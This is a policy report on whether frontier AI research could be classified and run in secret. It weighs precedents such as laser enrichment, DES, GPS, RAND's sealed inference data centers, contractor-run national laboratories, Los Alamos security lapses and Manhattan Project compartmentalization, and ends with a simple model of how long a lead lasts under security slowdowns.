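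Officials usually list what is secret about a program in a classification guide. A contractor on a classified project normally also needs the agency's permission to publish even unclassified information about the work, so in practice the agency would decide when the product could go on sale. Officials are more likely to lose their jobs for approving a release that goes wrong than for delaying a harmless product by six months, so companies can expect delays.

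The government has already restricted unclassified models. The export-control directive of June 2026, which led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, was the first known use of that authority against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic said officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's limits on cybersecurity tasks. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that when the government lifted the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model. Companies also have a voluntary arrangement to give officials early access before release. A model from a classified program might have to go through all of these reviews.

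### Secret processes with public products

Companies have long sold ordinary products made with secret technology. Commercial enrichment plants, for example, use classified machines to increase the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that reactors need, and sell the enriched uranium to power companies.

The laser enrichment process SILEX, mentioned earlier, is the closest match to an AI company's position because it began as a private invention. The Australian company Silex Systems started developing it in 1992, and the American company USEC bought rights to it in 1996. In June 2001 the Department of Energy announced in its *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) that parts of it were now Restricted Data, without saying which. An official quoted in Secrecy News' *DOE CLASSIFIES PRIVATELY HELD INFO* (2001) said that the classification process had been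 "non-adversarial" and that the owners wouldn't contest the decision.

Classification didn't end the business or prevent foreign ownership of it. In 2006, Silex Systems licensed the enrichment technology to Global Laser Enrichment, an American venture that Silex now owns with the Canadian uranium company Cameco. The partners are developing the technology in Sydney, North Carolina and Kentucky. AI companies with foreign investors might likewise be able to keep them if their work were classified.

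They would not want to copy the venture's schedule. FAS reported that the venture got a license for a commercial plant in North Carolina. But when Breakthrough Journal's *Will Laser Enrichment Be the Future of Nuclear Fuel?* was published, the venture was running a test module there and waiting for meaningful federal funding. Secrecy may not be the main reason for the delay, since demand for enriched uranium was weak for much of this time.

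An AI company could try to guard its weights as an enrichment company guards its machines, and sell only the model's answers. But a competitor can train a model on those answers, while nobody can build an enrichment plant by studying reactor fuel. An enrichment company also has only a few plants and customers. The other private inventions that officials told FAS they recalled classifying, a laser enrichment method and some of KMS Fusion's laser fusion technology, weren't mass-market products either.

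Encryption offers a precedent with a mass market. In 1977 the US government published the Data Encryption Standard, which IBM had designed with help from the National Security Agency, and banks around the world adopted it. Anyone could read the algorithm, but IBM and the agency kept some of the reasons for its design secret, including its resistance to a powerful method of attack they already knew. Academic researchers rediscovered the method around 1990, and in 1994 IBM confirmed that it had known about the method when it designed the standard.

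The secret therefore survived for over a decade in a product that any expert could examine. The secrecy also somewhat reduced trust in the government, because many people suspected that the agency had hidden a weakness in the standard. An AI training method probably wouldn't stay secret as long, because thousands of well-paid people at competing companies are looking for the same improvements, while few people outside government worked on encryption in the 1970s.

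### Releasing models later, or weaker ones

A company could use each new model internally for some months before selling it. Companies already do this to some extent. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Acharya and Delaney, 2025) notes that OpenAI planned to wait months before releasing a model that had performed at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition. According to the paper, companies increasingly keep internal models that are considerably more advanced than the public ones, and these can speed up research on the next generation.

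A delay protects a model only until its release, so it preserves a lead about as long as the delay. It also costs money. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from about $4.7 billion to $17 billion between the first and third quarters of 2026. If all its sales had run six months behind, its third-quarter revenue would have been $12 billion lower. That is an upper limit, because some of the growth came from new customers for existing models.

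A rule that applied to every American company would hurt each one less, but customers could still turn to foreign models. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems that anyone can download.

Acharya and Delaney raise a different objection, which is that the public, policymakers and outside auditors can't see the dangers of a model that stays inside a company. They want such models to have more oversight and better protection from spies.

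A company could instead keep its best model permanently internal and sell a weaker one. The public model would need its own, less capable weights, which the company could produce by distilling the stronger model. The company would then lose much less if someone stole the public model. Selling the same model with different safeguards wouldn't give this protection. Fable 5, which Anthropic sold to the general public, is the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, so a thief who stole Fable's weights would have Mythos too.

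People who know that a better version of a product exists may find ways around the limits of their own, as users of the satellite navigation system GPS did. Until 2000, the US military deliberately degraded the public signal so that civilian receivers were accurate only to about 100 meters. Users got around this with ground stations that broadcast corrections, and the US Coast Guard itself ran a network of these stations. Buyers of a weaker AI model would also try to get more out of it, for example by combining several models or giving one more time to work on a problem. An AI company also has competitors that may sell something better, which the operators of GPS did not have at the time.

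*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests a compromise in which a weaker "gateway" model writes the customer's answer and queries the strong model for help. The strong model sits behind a strict data limit and returns only very short replies. If it sent ten bits, the number in the paper's title, for each of a billion requests a day, the total would be 1.25 gigabytes a day, or about 38 gigabytes a month, which would fit under RAND's 50-gigabyte limit. Customers would still get worse answers than the strong model could write, and long programming jobs might need far more than ten bits of help.

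### RAND's sealed data center

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a purpose-built SL5 facility for running finished models. The facility would be divided into strictly separate parts and use data diodes, which are one-way links also used in classified networks. Questions can enter through one diode and answers can leave through another, so an outside hacker never gets a two-way connection. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the rules for passing data between the parts meet their specification, whereas ordinary testing checks only some cases.

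A diode alone wouldn't keep the weights in, because an outgoing link can carry stolen data as easily as answers. Protection depends on the components that control what may pass. RAND wants these to have as few features as possible, since engineers can prove much more about a small, simple circuit than about a general-purpose computer. The facility would run fixed software, with limited connections and restricted physical access.

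Comer and Young (2026) made similar choices in their presentation *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. They settled on a service that tolerates delays and interruptions, with no networking and very few people on site. The presentation apparently comes from related work, as Comer is at RAND.

These limits rule out most of the commercial market. Someone using a chatbot expects a reply within seconds, and a coding agent may call the model hundreds of times for one job. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but acknowledges that its restrictions limit general use. The design would suit the small secure sites that Nevo wants the government to build.

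RAND says that builders could use proven technologies today, but it calls for detailed design and prototyping, so the combination is still untested. Nobody knows what such a site would cost or how well it would withstand skilled attackers. A mathematical proof covers only what is in the specification, and the AI chips are too complicated for engineers to verify completely. Fixed software could also inconvenience a company that replaces its models every few months. An authorized user could still distill the model from its answers, though no faster than the outgoing link allowed.

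A mass-market service would need protection that works in ordinary data centers. *AI Security Priorities* proposes a "secure weight module", much like the sealed hardware that RAND wanted in 2024. If it worked, a company could put copies of its model in rented buildings without trusting the landlord. But the largest models run on many chips, so the device would have to enclose all the chips or connect them securely, and nobody has built one.

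Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs have described "confidential inference", in which protected hardware isolates the model and proves what software it is running. This is closer to practical use, although elsiejang1 notes that Google's AI chips, which Anthropic uses heavily, did not yet support the necessary protections.

### Commercial models on classified networks

Moving a finished commercial model into a classified network is much easier than developing one in secret and selling it to the public. In 2024 Microsoft installed OpenAI's GPT-4 in an isolated cloud for American intelligence agencies, and Anthropic and the software company Palantir offered Claude to agencies for work up to the Secret level. The installation of o3 at Los Alamos and the Pentagon's deals with OpenAI and Google came later.

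Running a commercial model on a classified network suits both the company and the agency because the company has already developed the model in the open and sold it to everyone else. The model isn't secret when it enters the network, its users already have clearances, and nothing has to leave. Microsoft set up GPT-4 so that it could read the agencies' files but not learn from them, which kept secrets out of the weights. An agency that does train a model on secret documents can keep the result on the classified network.

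The agencies pay the developer, but it learns little from them because it normally can't see their questions or use them to improve the next model, whereas its commercial customers report faults and show it what people want.

A company that developed models in secret and sold them publicly would have to move the weights out of the classified network. Security staff allow this for documents because a specialist can read each one and look for secrets. Nobody can read 2 terabytes of weights this way. Testers could question the model for weeks without finding every secret that a skilled customer might extract. Officials would have to decide whether to approve the weights based on how the company trained them and what the tests found. If they approved them, they would have to accept some risk of being wrong about a product that a billion people could use the next day.

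## Could the national laboratories be the template?

Private organizations run the US nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia under contract, an arrangement called government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO). Their researchers do secret research on government property but aren't civil servants. Nevo would run his secure data centers in much the same way. A government that wanted to control frontier AI would probably consider this model before trying to hire thousands of researchers as federal employees.

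### How a GOCO laboratory works

The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, and contractors run all but one of them. The government owns the land, buildings and equipment. The contractor may be a university, a nonprofit, a company or a partnership, and it employs the staff. Glauthier, Cohon and colleagues (2015), who reviewed the laboratories for Congress, write that the government decides what research the country needs and the contractor decides how to do it.

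The department usually invites bids for a multiyear contract. It reimburses the contractor's approved costs, including salaries, and also pays a fee. At many laboratories, some or all of the fee depends on an annual grade. The table shows the maximum award fee each weapons laboratory's contractor could earn in fiscal year 2014. The average for the department's laboratories was 1.76 percent of their funding from the department.

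| Laboratory | Total budget | Staff | Available award fee | Fee as share of department funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore | $1.45 billion | 5,700 | $45.9 million | 3.83 percent |
| Los Alamos | $2.2 billion | 9,500 | $63.4 million | 3.17 percent |
| Sandia | $2.75 billion | 11,000 | $28.1 million | 1.56 percent |

Contractors accept these small fees partly because they take little risk. The department normally covers legal claims against them unless their managers acted in bad faith, and the Price-Anderson Act protects them from the cost of nuclear accidents. The government owns most of the data the laboratories produce and can use their inventions. A nonprofit contractor can often keep the patents on unclassified work, but the government can claim those from nuclear weapons programs.

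Open and classified research share a site but use separate buildings, fenced areas and networks. Foreign scientists can work in the open parts, and the laboratories publish a great deal. Glauthier and colleagues analyzed more than 300,000 laboratory papers from the previous decade and found that about 75 percent had a coauthor from outside the laboratory system.

### A wartime bargain

The army couldn't easily recruit physicists to a military laboratory, so in 1943 it hired the University of California to run Los Alamos. The university handled payroll and purchasing, while the army set the goal and controlled security. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. DuPont wanted to avoid accusations of profiting from the war, and it made the government accept liability for accidents.

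Congress formalized these operating contracts in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. They lasted because they let the government hire scientists outside civil service rules, and because many scientists preferred working for a university to working for a federal agency. According to Glauthier and colleagues, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, the only one the department runs itself, had not consistently matched the research of the best contractor-run laboratories. That comparison isn't quite fair, since about 90 percent of that laboratory's money went outside it or to managing programs.

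The early contractors also had no competing product. AT&T ran Sandia from 1949 to 1993 without taking a fee, which was easier because its business was telephone service. An AI company would be giving the government control of the product it sells.

### The same terms for an AI company

If the government built a secure campus and hired an AI company to do its frontier research there, the company would bring weights and methods it had developed with private money, and the government would have to buy or license them. The main legal advantage of this arrangement is that officials could classify whatever the staff produced without a new law, as they can under any secret government contract. However, the company might not own its next model.

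Anthropic's shareholders would earn a poor return under the laboratories' fee arrangement. The company's operating costs in the third quarter of 2026 were about $17.6 billion, an annual rate of about $70 billion. If the government reimbursed all of that and added the average laboratory fee of 1.76 percent, Anthropic would earn about $1.2 billion a year. Even if all of that went to the investors who bought part of the company for $81 billion in November, their return would be about 1.5 percent a year, less than they could get from government bonds. The government could buy out the shareholders instead, but the Constitution requires it to pay fair value for property it takes.

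**Salaries.** The department reimburses only the pay it considers reasonable, though a contractor can use its fee to make up some of the difference. OpenAI's stock compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Replacing that for 3,000 technical staff would cost $4.5 billion a year, nearly four times the fee.

**Computing.** At Amazon's price, a gigawatt of computing costs about $38 billion. The federal government has no separate capital budget, so the money would normally have to come from annual appropriations. The laboratories have struggled to fund even ordinary building work this way. In 2015 they had $2.2 billion in overdue repairs, and none of their proposals to build research facilities with private financing had gone forward since 2007. The government could rent computing from a hyperscaler, but then it wouldn't own the project's most expensive asset.

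**Commercial sales.** Federal rules bar these laboratories from using their special access and government facilities to compete with private companies. A GOCO laboratory therefore almost certainly couldn't run a commercial service like ChatGPT. It could license a model to its operator, but the operator would then have to get the weights out of the classified network, and its competitors would want the same license.

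**Liability.** An AI company might welcome the laboratories' liability protection. A 1958 law lets agencies protect defense contractors from the cost of unusually hazardous risks, so Congress might not have to write an AI version of Price-Anderson. But this protection would cover only work done for the government, and the company would probably still be liable for what it sold to the public.

The government can replace a laboratory's contractor without moving the laboratory. In 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository, and the Department of Energy paid the laboratory's operator only about a tenth of the fee it could have earned. A different partnership took over in 2018, and most of the staff kept their jobs under the new employer.

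This threat would be weaker against an AI company. Researchers who owned shares in the company might leave with it, and a competitor that took over the laboratory would learn the company's methods. The government could reduce the second problem by hiring an operator that sold no AI, but it would then lose much of the expertise it wanted from a contractor.

### The difference in size

The three weapons laboratories together had a budget of $6.4 billion and 26,200 staff in 2014. All 17 laboratories received $14.3 billion that year, which is less than Anthropic's operating costs in one quarter of 2026. Even if the weapons laboratories had tripled their budgets since then, they would spend only a little over 25% as much as Anthropic.

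The gap in computing is even wider, since El Capitan has about a thirtieth of the power of Anthropic and Amazon's campus in Indiana. The laboratories could therefore lend a national AI project their contracts, guards and clearance offices, but Congress would have to pay for nearly everything else. A project as large as Anthropic would also cost more than the rest of the laboratory system, so it would attract attention from Congress.

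### Two security failures at Los Alamos

Government ownership doesn't guarantee good security, as two cases at Los Alamos showed. Wen Ho Lee, an American citizen born in Taiwan, worked there on computer programs that simulate nuclear explosions. In the late 1990s the FBI suspected him of giving China information about a warhead. It found no proof, but discovered that in 1993 and 1994 he had moved weapons code and data from the classified network to an unclassified one and copied them to tapes. He made another tape in 1997.

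The files totaled about 800 megabytes. A link capped at 1 megabyte a second, as in the earlier example, could carry them in less than 14 minutes, and a company's training code might well be smaller. Lee had a clearance and worked on an isolated network, but neither stopped him from copying the files. A monitoring system reportedly flagged some of the transfers, and nobody followed up.

The investigation was also a failure. Prosecutors charged Lee with 59 offenses in December 1999 but never with espionage, and he spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. An FBI agent then admitted giving incorrect testimony. Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling information, and the judge apologized to him. Lee said he had destroyed the missing tapes, which investigators never found. Asian American academic groups urged scientists to boycott jobs at the laboratories. A similar case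 at an AI company with hundreds of Chinese-born researchers could drive away far more expertise than one spy could steal.

In May 2000, as a wildfire approached Los Alamos, staff checked a vault and found that two hard drives were missing. The drives held nuclear weapons data for a team that responds to nuclear emergencies. The laboratory took about three weeks to tell the department. In June the drives turned up behind a photocopier, in an area that searchers had already checked. Prosecutors charged nobody. People with access to the vault didn't have to sign the drives out, so investigators had no record of who took them.

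Better controls on copying, like those RAND recommends for weights, would have helped in both cases. A private company can adopt them without becoming a government laboratory. The laboratories have tightened their rules since 2000, partly because of these cases, so the failures are better evidence of the laboratory model's weaknesses than of how secure Los Alamos is today.

### How oversight became micromanagement

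In 1999, Congress responded to fears of Chinese espionage by creating the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) as a semi-independent agency within the Department of Energy. Fifteen years later, a panel led by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, reviewed the results for Congress. The National Academies' *Summary from the Study's First Report* reports the panel's conclusion that the governance structures and many practices were "inefficient and ineffective" and put the whole enterprise at risk over the long term.

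Augustine complained that the people responsible for getting work done often found their decisions "ignored or overturned" (Nextgov, *U.S. Nuclear Security Agency Has 'Failed,' Advisory Panel Says*, 2014). Mies (2016) traced the trouble to a loss of interest after the Cold War, when nuclear weapons became "orphans" in both the executive branch and Congress. AI gets plenty of political attention now, so that explanation wouldn't apply to a new AI laboratory. But the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board (2015), summarizing concerns about the weapons program, also listed risk avoidance and excessive control by the NNSA. Those problems could easily develop in a program that frightens politicians.

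Glauthier and colleagues blamed both the laboratories and the department. Laboratories hid emerging problems from the department and quietly started new programs. The department stopped trusting them and imposed more milestones, budget limits and rules, even on harmless matters such as human resources. People at the laboratories joked that almost anyone in the chain could reject a request but only the highest level could approve one. Livermore's local federal office alone carried out more than 1,000 walk-through inspections a year.

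The way money reached the laboratories would be particularly hard on an AI company. In 2014, Congress made a single appropriation for nuclear weapons, which officials divided into 1,278 separate pots before it reached the sites. The NNSA needed approval from Congress to move more than $5 million or 10 percent of the funding, whichever was lower, between the main budget lines, and approval took three to six months. Anthropic spends $5 million about every 40 minutes. An AI company that had to wait months to shift money from a failed training run to a promising one would soon fall behind.

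Overhead is a smaller problem. For each dollar that the weapons laboratories spent directly on a project, they spent 85 cents on overhead such as administration and security. The department's other laboratories spent 58 cents, about the same as leading universities. Work that cost $1.58 at the other laboratories cost 17 percent more, $1.85, at a weapons laboratory. Glauthier and colleagues found this understandable given the nuclear and classified work. An AI laboratory wouldn't have to guard plutonium, and most of its money would go to computing, so its overhead rate could be much lower.

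The department has found these problems hard to fix. Glauthier and colleagues counted more than 50 earlier reviews over four decades, with strikingly similar criticisms. *DOE Responds to Commission Finding Dysfunctional Relationship Between Department and National Labs* (Ambrose, 2016) reported that the department largely agreed with their findings. Yet in 2022 an internal NNSA review still recommended ending annual award fees, which Glauthier and colleagues had wanted to replace with fixed ones. The reviewers saw a conflict between national security and contractors' profits, and found that the contractors' parent companies helped little, according to *NNSA report calls for reform of management and ops contracts* (Leone, 2022). An AI company would bring its own researchers and methods, so it would probably contribute more than the typical parent company, but its conflict of interest would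 also be larger.

The laboratories still do good research, and Glauthier and colleagues didn't consider them inefficient overall. They noted that Pacific Northwest and Brookhaven, which aren't weapons laboratories, had much better relations with the department than a decade earlier. Congress could also give a new AI laboratory one large, flexible appropriation and a fixed fee from the start, but it would have to resist adding controls after the first scandal.

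### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

The installation of o3 at Los Alamos shows how the government gets frontier AI today. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* describes a plan to work with Microsoft to put an OpenAI reasoning model on the Venado supercomputer for researchers from all three weapons laboratories to share. The laboratory had always intended to move Venado to the classified network, and did so after about a year of open science, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025).

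The agreement put OpenAI's model weights on the world's 19th-fastest supercomputer at the time, inside a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratory. It did not change who owned OpenAI or how the company did research. The laboratory was a customer with unusually secure premises, and it would depend on OpenAI for a better model.

### The Genesis Mission

The government's largest AI program at the laboratories is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an executive order, calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but the mission's purpose is to apply AI to scientific discovery. The Department of Energy is to connect its supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories in a single platform. The order does not provide for taking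 over AI companies or classifying their research.

Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has complained that people focus too much on the AI. "It's AI for something — for science, for engineering," he said in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*. The mission's projects fit that description. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 that share $159 million, including a simulation of a fusion device, a database of RNA structures and a system for running particle accelerators. By then, the mission had started 297 projects from more than 5,000 proposals.

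According to *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026), the NNSA's part of the work includes classified AI development, but public accounts give little detail. The known budget of about $7.5 billion is far too small to train a frontier model in competition with the companies. It would cover Anthropic's operating costs for less than six weeks. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion. Industry has committed another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and similar contributions.

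Congress has been cautious about paying for more. Both chambers rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft in November would cap Genesis work at about $468 million across three offices. According to Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil has also denied reports that his office was taking money from other research to pay for the mission. A GOCO laboratory for frontier AI would need perhaps a hundred times the Senate's proposed cap every year.

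The companies have given up little control by joining. Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia are partners, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026), and the mission's consortium has grown to around 70 members. Teams typically keep their inventions while the government gets the right to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. The executive order also requires standard partnership agreements, vetting of users and rules for classified data. A later government could reuse these arrangements for a secret project, which would save it some months of negotiation.

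### Research centers and secret divisions

The government could get secret AI work done without owning a laboratory. An agency can sponsor a federally funded research and development center to do long-term work that its own staff and ordinary contractors can't do as well. The 16 contractor-run national laboratories are all such centers, but other centers own or lease their own buildings. One is run by the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the government on space programs. Companies can show such a center their secrets with some confidence because it doesn't compete with them. That would suit testing companies' models better than developing new ones.

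A defense contractor with a secret division still has shareholders and other customers. Lockheed developed the F-117 stealth fighter in its Skunk Works division while another part of the company built airliners.

| | GOCO laboratory | Other federally funded center | Contractor's secret division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the site | The government | Often the organization that runs it | Usually the company |
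| What the operator earns | Costs plus a small fee | Costs plus a small fee, or none | Profit on each contract |
| Sales to the public | Largely ruled out | Largely ruled out | Allowed for the rest of the company |
| Who would own a new model | Usually the government | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |

An AI company would find the secret division easiest to accept, because it could start with one contract and a few hundred cleared staff, and nobody would have to buy out its investors. But a better way to train a secret model would usually improve the public one too, whereas Lockheed's airliners didn't need stealth technology. Cleared researchers would have to watch their colleagues spend months looking for a method the secret division already had, or find some excuse to steer them toward it.

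## How much would secrecy slow the work?

Secrecy slows work when people outside the secret division spend months looking for a method it already has. It also causes delays when people wait for access, miss errors that an outsider would have caught, work with old tools, or have to stop after a security lapse. All of this has happened in military and nuclear programs. However, some secret programs were remarkably fast, and no published study appears to have measured the total delay secrecy would cause at an AI company.

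### Where the time goes

The Navy's A-12, a stealth attack aircraft, may be the most expensive example of duplicated work. The Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop it in 1988, after Lockheed and Northrop had built stealth aircraft in other secret programs. The project fell far behind schedule, and the Pentagon canceled it in January 1991. The two companies argued in court that the government had failed to share what it already knew about stealth. The courts never ruled on that claim because trying it would have exposed state secrets.

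Even people with clearances may have to wait for access. *Understanding Security Costs*, part of the Joint Security Commission's 1994 report to the Pentagon and the CIA, describes a contractor that needed to move 170 employees to a project for the Defense Intelligence Agency. All of them had clearances on record in a shared database, but the agency demanded new personal histories and decided each case again. After six months it had processed 32 people. At that pace, processing all 170 would have taken more than two and a half years. An AI company that got its staff cleared in the average 243 days could still face a similar wait for each compartment.

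Mistakes also last longer when few people are allowed to see the work. Quist blames secrecy for the British navy's choice, in 1912 and 1913, of an inferior system for aiming its warships' guns, which badly hurt the navy at the Battle of Jutland. Historians still argue about how much better the rejected system was. The German nuclear program made a clearer mistake. Its physicists mismeasured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and gave up on graphite, a form of carbon, as a material for reactors. American physicists had the right figure but didn't publish it, so the Germans didn't learn of their error during the war.

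AI companies already keep their most important methods from outside reviewers. Compartments would also exclude reviewers inside the company, such as a colleague on another team who might notice that a result looks too good to be true.

Getting tools onto classified networks causes a smaller but more regular delay. Livermore's language model service reached the classified network seven months after the unclassified ones. The computing capacity of the largest AI site doubles in about the same time.

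### The 2004 shutdown at Los Alamos

On July 16, 2004, the director of Los Alamos suspended nearly all of the laboratory's work after staff reported two classified computer disks missing and a laser partially blinded a student. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) describes how the work resumed in stages. The laboratory divided its work into 384 activities and judged 341 of them low-risk, including administration and unclassified computing. Nearly all of these resumed by mid-August. The 18 most hazardous activities, which included work with nuclear materials and removable classified disks, mostly resumed between October and February. Some critical explosive tests continued during the shutdown, but they needed special supervision until May 2005.

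The laboratory estimated the cost at $121 million, while the National Nuclear Security Administration gave an upper limit of $370 million. GAO considered neither figure accurate. The laboratory hadn't recorded how its staff spent their time and left out much of the administrative cost. The agency counted a whole unit as idle until its last activity resumed, even though most people had gone back to work by then. The laboratory spent roughly $2.2 billion a year, so the two estimates equal about three weeks and nine weeks of its budget.

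The disks had never existed. AP's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly* reports that the laboratory might have found this out quickly if two employees hadn't falsified an inventory sheet.

Secrecy was only part of the reason for the shutdown, because the director was also worried about a series of accidents. Open laboratories stop work for safety reasons too. The Stanford Linear Accelerator Center halted operations from October 2004 to March 2005 after an electrical accident injured a worker. But an open laboratory wouldn't have to stop all work to look for a missing disk, because anyone would be allowed to read what was on it.

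Almost all the Los Alamos programs had caught up by the end of September 2005, according to the managers GAO interviewed. The nuclear weapons program changed only one major delivery date, though its scientists had less time to analyze tests and correct designs. A program with deadlines years away can absorb a delay like this, but an AI company a few months ahead of its rivals may not be able to, and its expensive chips would sit idle in the meantime.

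### What security costs in money

The Joint Security Commission tried to find out what the government and its contractors spent on security, and concluded that "no one has a good handle on what security really costs". It did get some usable figures for direct costs, such as guards, locks and document control. These were 0.5 to 1 percent of total operating costs in unclassified programs, 1 to 3 percent in ordinary classified programs, and 3 to 10 percent in unacknowledged programs, whose existence the government doesn't admit. One manager of a special access program thought security could take as much as 40 percent.

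Quist cites an even higher estimate, that information security can account for up to half the cost of a classified development project. The difference may come from hidden costs, which the Commission's percentages exclude. One defense company, for example, had to hide its connection to a site near Boston. The program manager made staff change planes on the way there, which added hours that wouldn't appear in any security budget.

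Security would probably make up a smaller share of an AI company's operating costs than of a defense contractor's, because wages made up 60 to 80 percent of what contractors billed for security, and AI companies spend far more on computing for each employee. Even if security added 10 percent, a company with Anthropic's operating costs would spend about $7 billion a year on it. That expense alone wouldn't slow research much, and preventing researchers from talking to each other would be a bigger problem.

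### Groves's compartments and Oppenheimer's colloquium

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, limited workers to the information their own jobs required. According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel between sites without his permission, and workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg 1995) notes that Groves considered the scientists' work crucial but only one of many critical parts of the project. Most of the workforce built and ran factories, and not knowing what the factory made didn't slow down a machine operator at Oak Ridge.

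Compartments did more harm to work that required invention. Szilard (1944) described the damage in detail in *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, his notes for a talk with Vannevar Bush, who had directed the uranium research before the army took over. From the fall of 1940, the rules stopped groups working on related uranium problems from exchanging views freely. At Columbia University, Szilard and Fermi were studying fission, while Harold Urey was studying how to separate the uranium isotope that a bomb needs. Szilard and Fermi had already made the relevant nuclear measurements, but they had too little contact with Urey to realize that the separated isotope would make a small bomb possible. Physicists in Britain, who could discuss both subjects, worked this out, and the British government pointed it out in mid-1941.

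If Szilard was right, compartments delayed one of the Manhattan Project's most important insights by up to about nine months. He also complained that officials often took four to eight months to recognize mistakes the scientists had seen immediately. For example, the scientists thought the engineering company Stone & Webster couldn't handle the plutonium plant, and officials took four months to agree.

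Szilard was not a neutral witness, and some of his technical judgments were wrong. He gave the plutonium reactors at Hanford and one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge little better than even odds of working, and both worked. He thought DuPont was wasting time on safety, but its engineers insisted on spare capacity, which let the first big reactor reach full power after an unexpected fission product had stopped the reaction. Some of the delays were simply due to bad management. In 1941 the head of the American uranium committee reportedly locked the British findings in his safe without showing them to the other members.

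The Department of Energy's online biography *Leo Szilard* reports that Groves drafted a letter in October 1942 suggesting that the government intern Szilard for the rest of the war, and that he kept Szilard under surveillance although investigators found nothing. A program that treats its critics this way will have trouble finding out how much secrecy slows its work, since the people who notice the delays have good reason to keep quiet. In 1946 testimony that Quist quotes, Groves admitted that the restrictions might sometimes prevent a scientist from doing his best work, but he thought military security mattered more.

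J. Robert Oppenheimer ran Los Alamos differently, insisting on weekly colloquia where the scientists could discuss hard problems, while relying on the fence and the censors to keep information from outsiders. The physicist John Manley, who helped him run the laboratory, guessed in an interview published by the Nuclear Museum that about 400 people attended meetings that were apparently these colloquia. They came to learn what was going on and to offer ideas.

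Los Alamos designed and built the bombs in less than three years, so strict secrecy toward outsiders evidently doesn't have to make research slow if the people inside can talk to each other. That openness weakened security, because one of the people inside was Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy. Quist adds that the Manhattan Project employed most of the leading nuclear physicists and chemists in the United States and allied countries. The people who could best use a discovery therefore had a good chance of hearing about it. No AI company employs most of the leading AI researchers, and a citizenship rule would exclude many of those who work at these companies now.

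### Secret aircraft that flew early

Some secret programs were much faster than comparable open ones. President Eisenhower approved the U-2 spy plane in November 1954, and it first flew in August 1955. Lockheed's Skunk Works division designed it for the CIA, at first with only a few dozen engineers. The same division had built a prototype jet fighter in 143 days during the Second World War. It later flew the F-117 stealth fighter less than three years after winning the contract.

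Secrecy helped the U-2 program mainly by limiting how many people were involved. Kelly Johnson, who ran the Skunk Works, wanted few engineers, few reports, and a customer who could make quick decisions. The CIA could pay for the aircraft without a public budget debate, and hardly anyone in Washington knew enough about it to interfere.

But small teams can be fast without a compartment. In 1940, under a British contract with no special secrecy, North American Aviation built the prototype P-51 Mustang fighter, except for its engine, in 102 days. Secrecy doesn't guarantee speed either. The Skunk Works' next spy plane for the CIA, which had to fly at three times the speed of sound, made its first flight about a year late. The Navy's stealth attack aircraft was developed in secret, but without a small team, and never flew. The small team and clear goal explain the U-2's speed better than secrecy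 does, although secrecy probably helped keep the team small.

A frontier AI developer doesn't much resemble that team. The U-2's designers had one customer who wanted 20 aircraft for one purpose, and they could use an existing engine. An AI company may have thousands of technical staff, depends on some of the largest data centers in the world, and can't know in advance which of its ideas will work. Officials would also be unlikely to leave a secret AI program alone. People who want the government to take charge of frontier AI usually want more supervision, so the program would probably have more inspectors and committees than AI companies have today.

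A small secret team inside a company might come closer to the U-2 model. DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when its models alarmed American investors in January 2025, so a small group can get near the frontier. But DeepSeek could build on published methods, and a secret team could do the same as long as enough of the field stayed open.

### How long would a lead last?

A simple model can show how these delays add up. Suppose an American developer has a lead of L months over its foreign rivals, meaning that they need L months to reach the point where it is today. Security then reduces its rate of progress by a fraction c, while the rivals continue at their old pace. In each month the developer makes only 1 − c months of progress, so its lead shrinks by c months. A one-time delay of D months, perhaps for a move to a new site or a shutdown like the one at Los Alamos, first takes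 D months off the lead. Once work resumes, the lead lasts for

(L − D) / c months.

If a developer has a four-month lead and secrecy slows its work by 20 percent, with no one-time delay, rivals catch up after 20 months. If the developer also loses three months at the start, only one month of its lead remains, and rivals catch up five months after work resumes. The table shows how many months a four-month lead lasts after work resumes.

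| One-time delay | 10 percent slower | 20 percent slower | 40 percent slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 20 | 10 |
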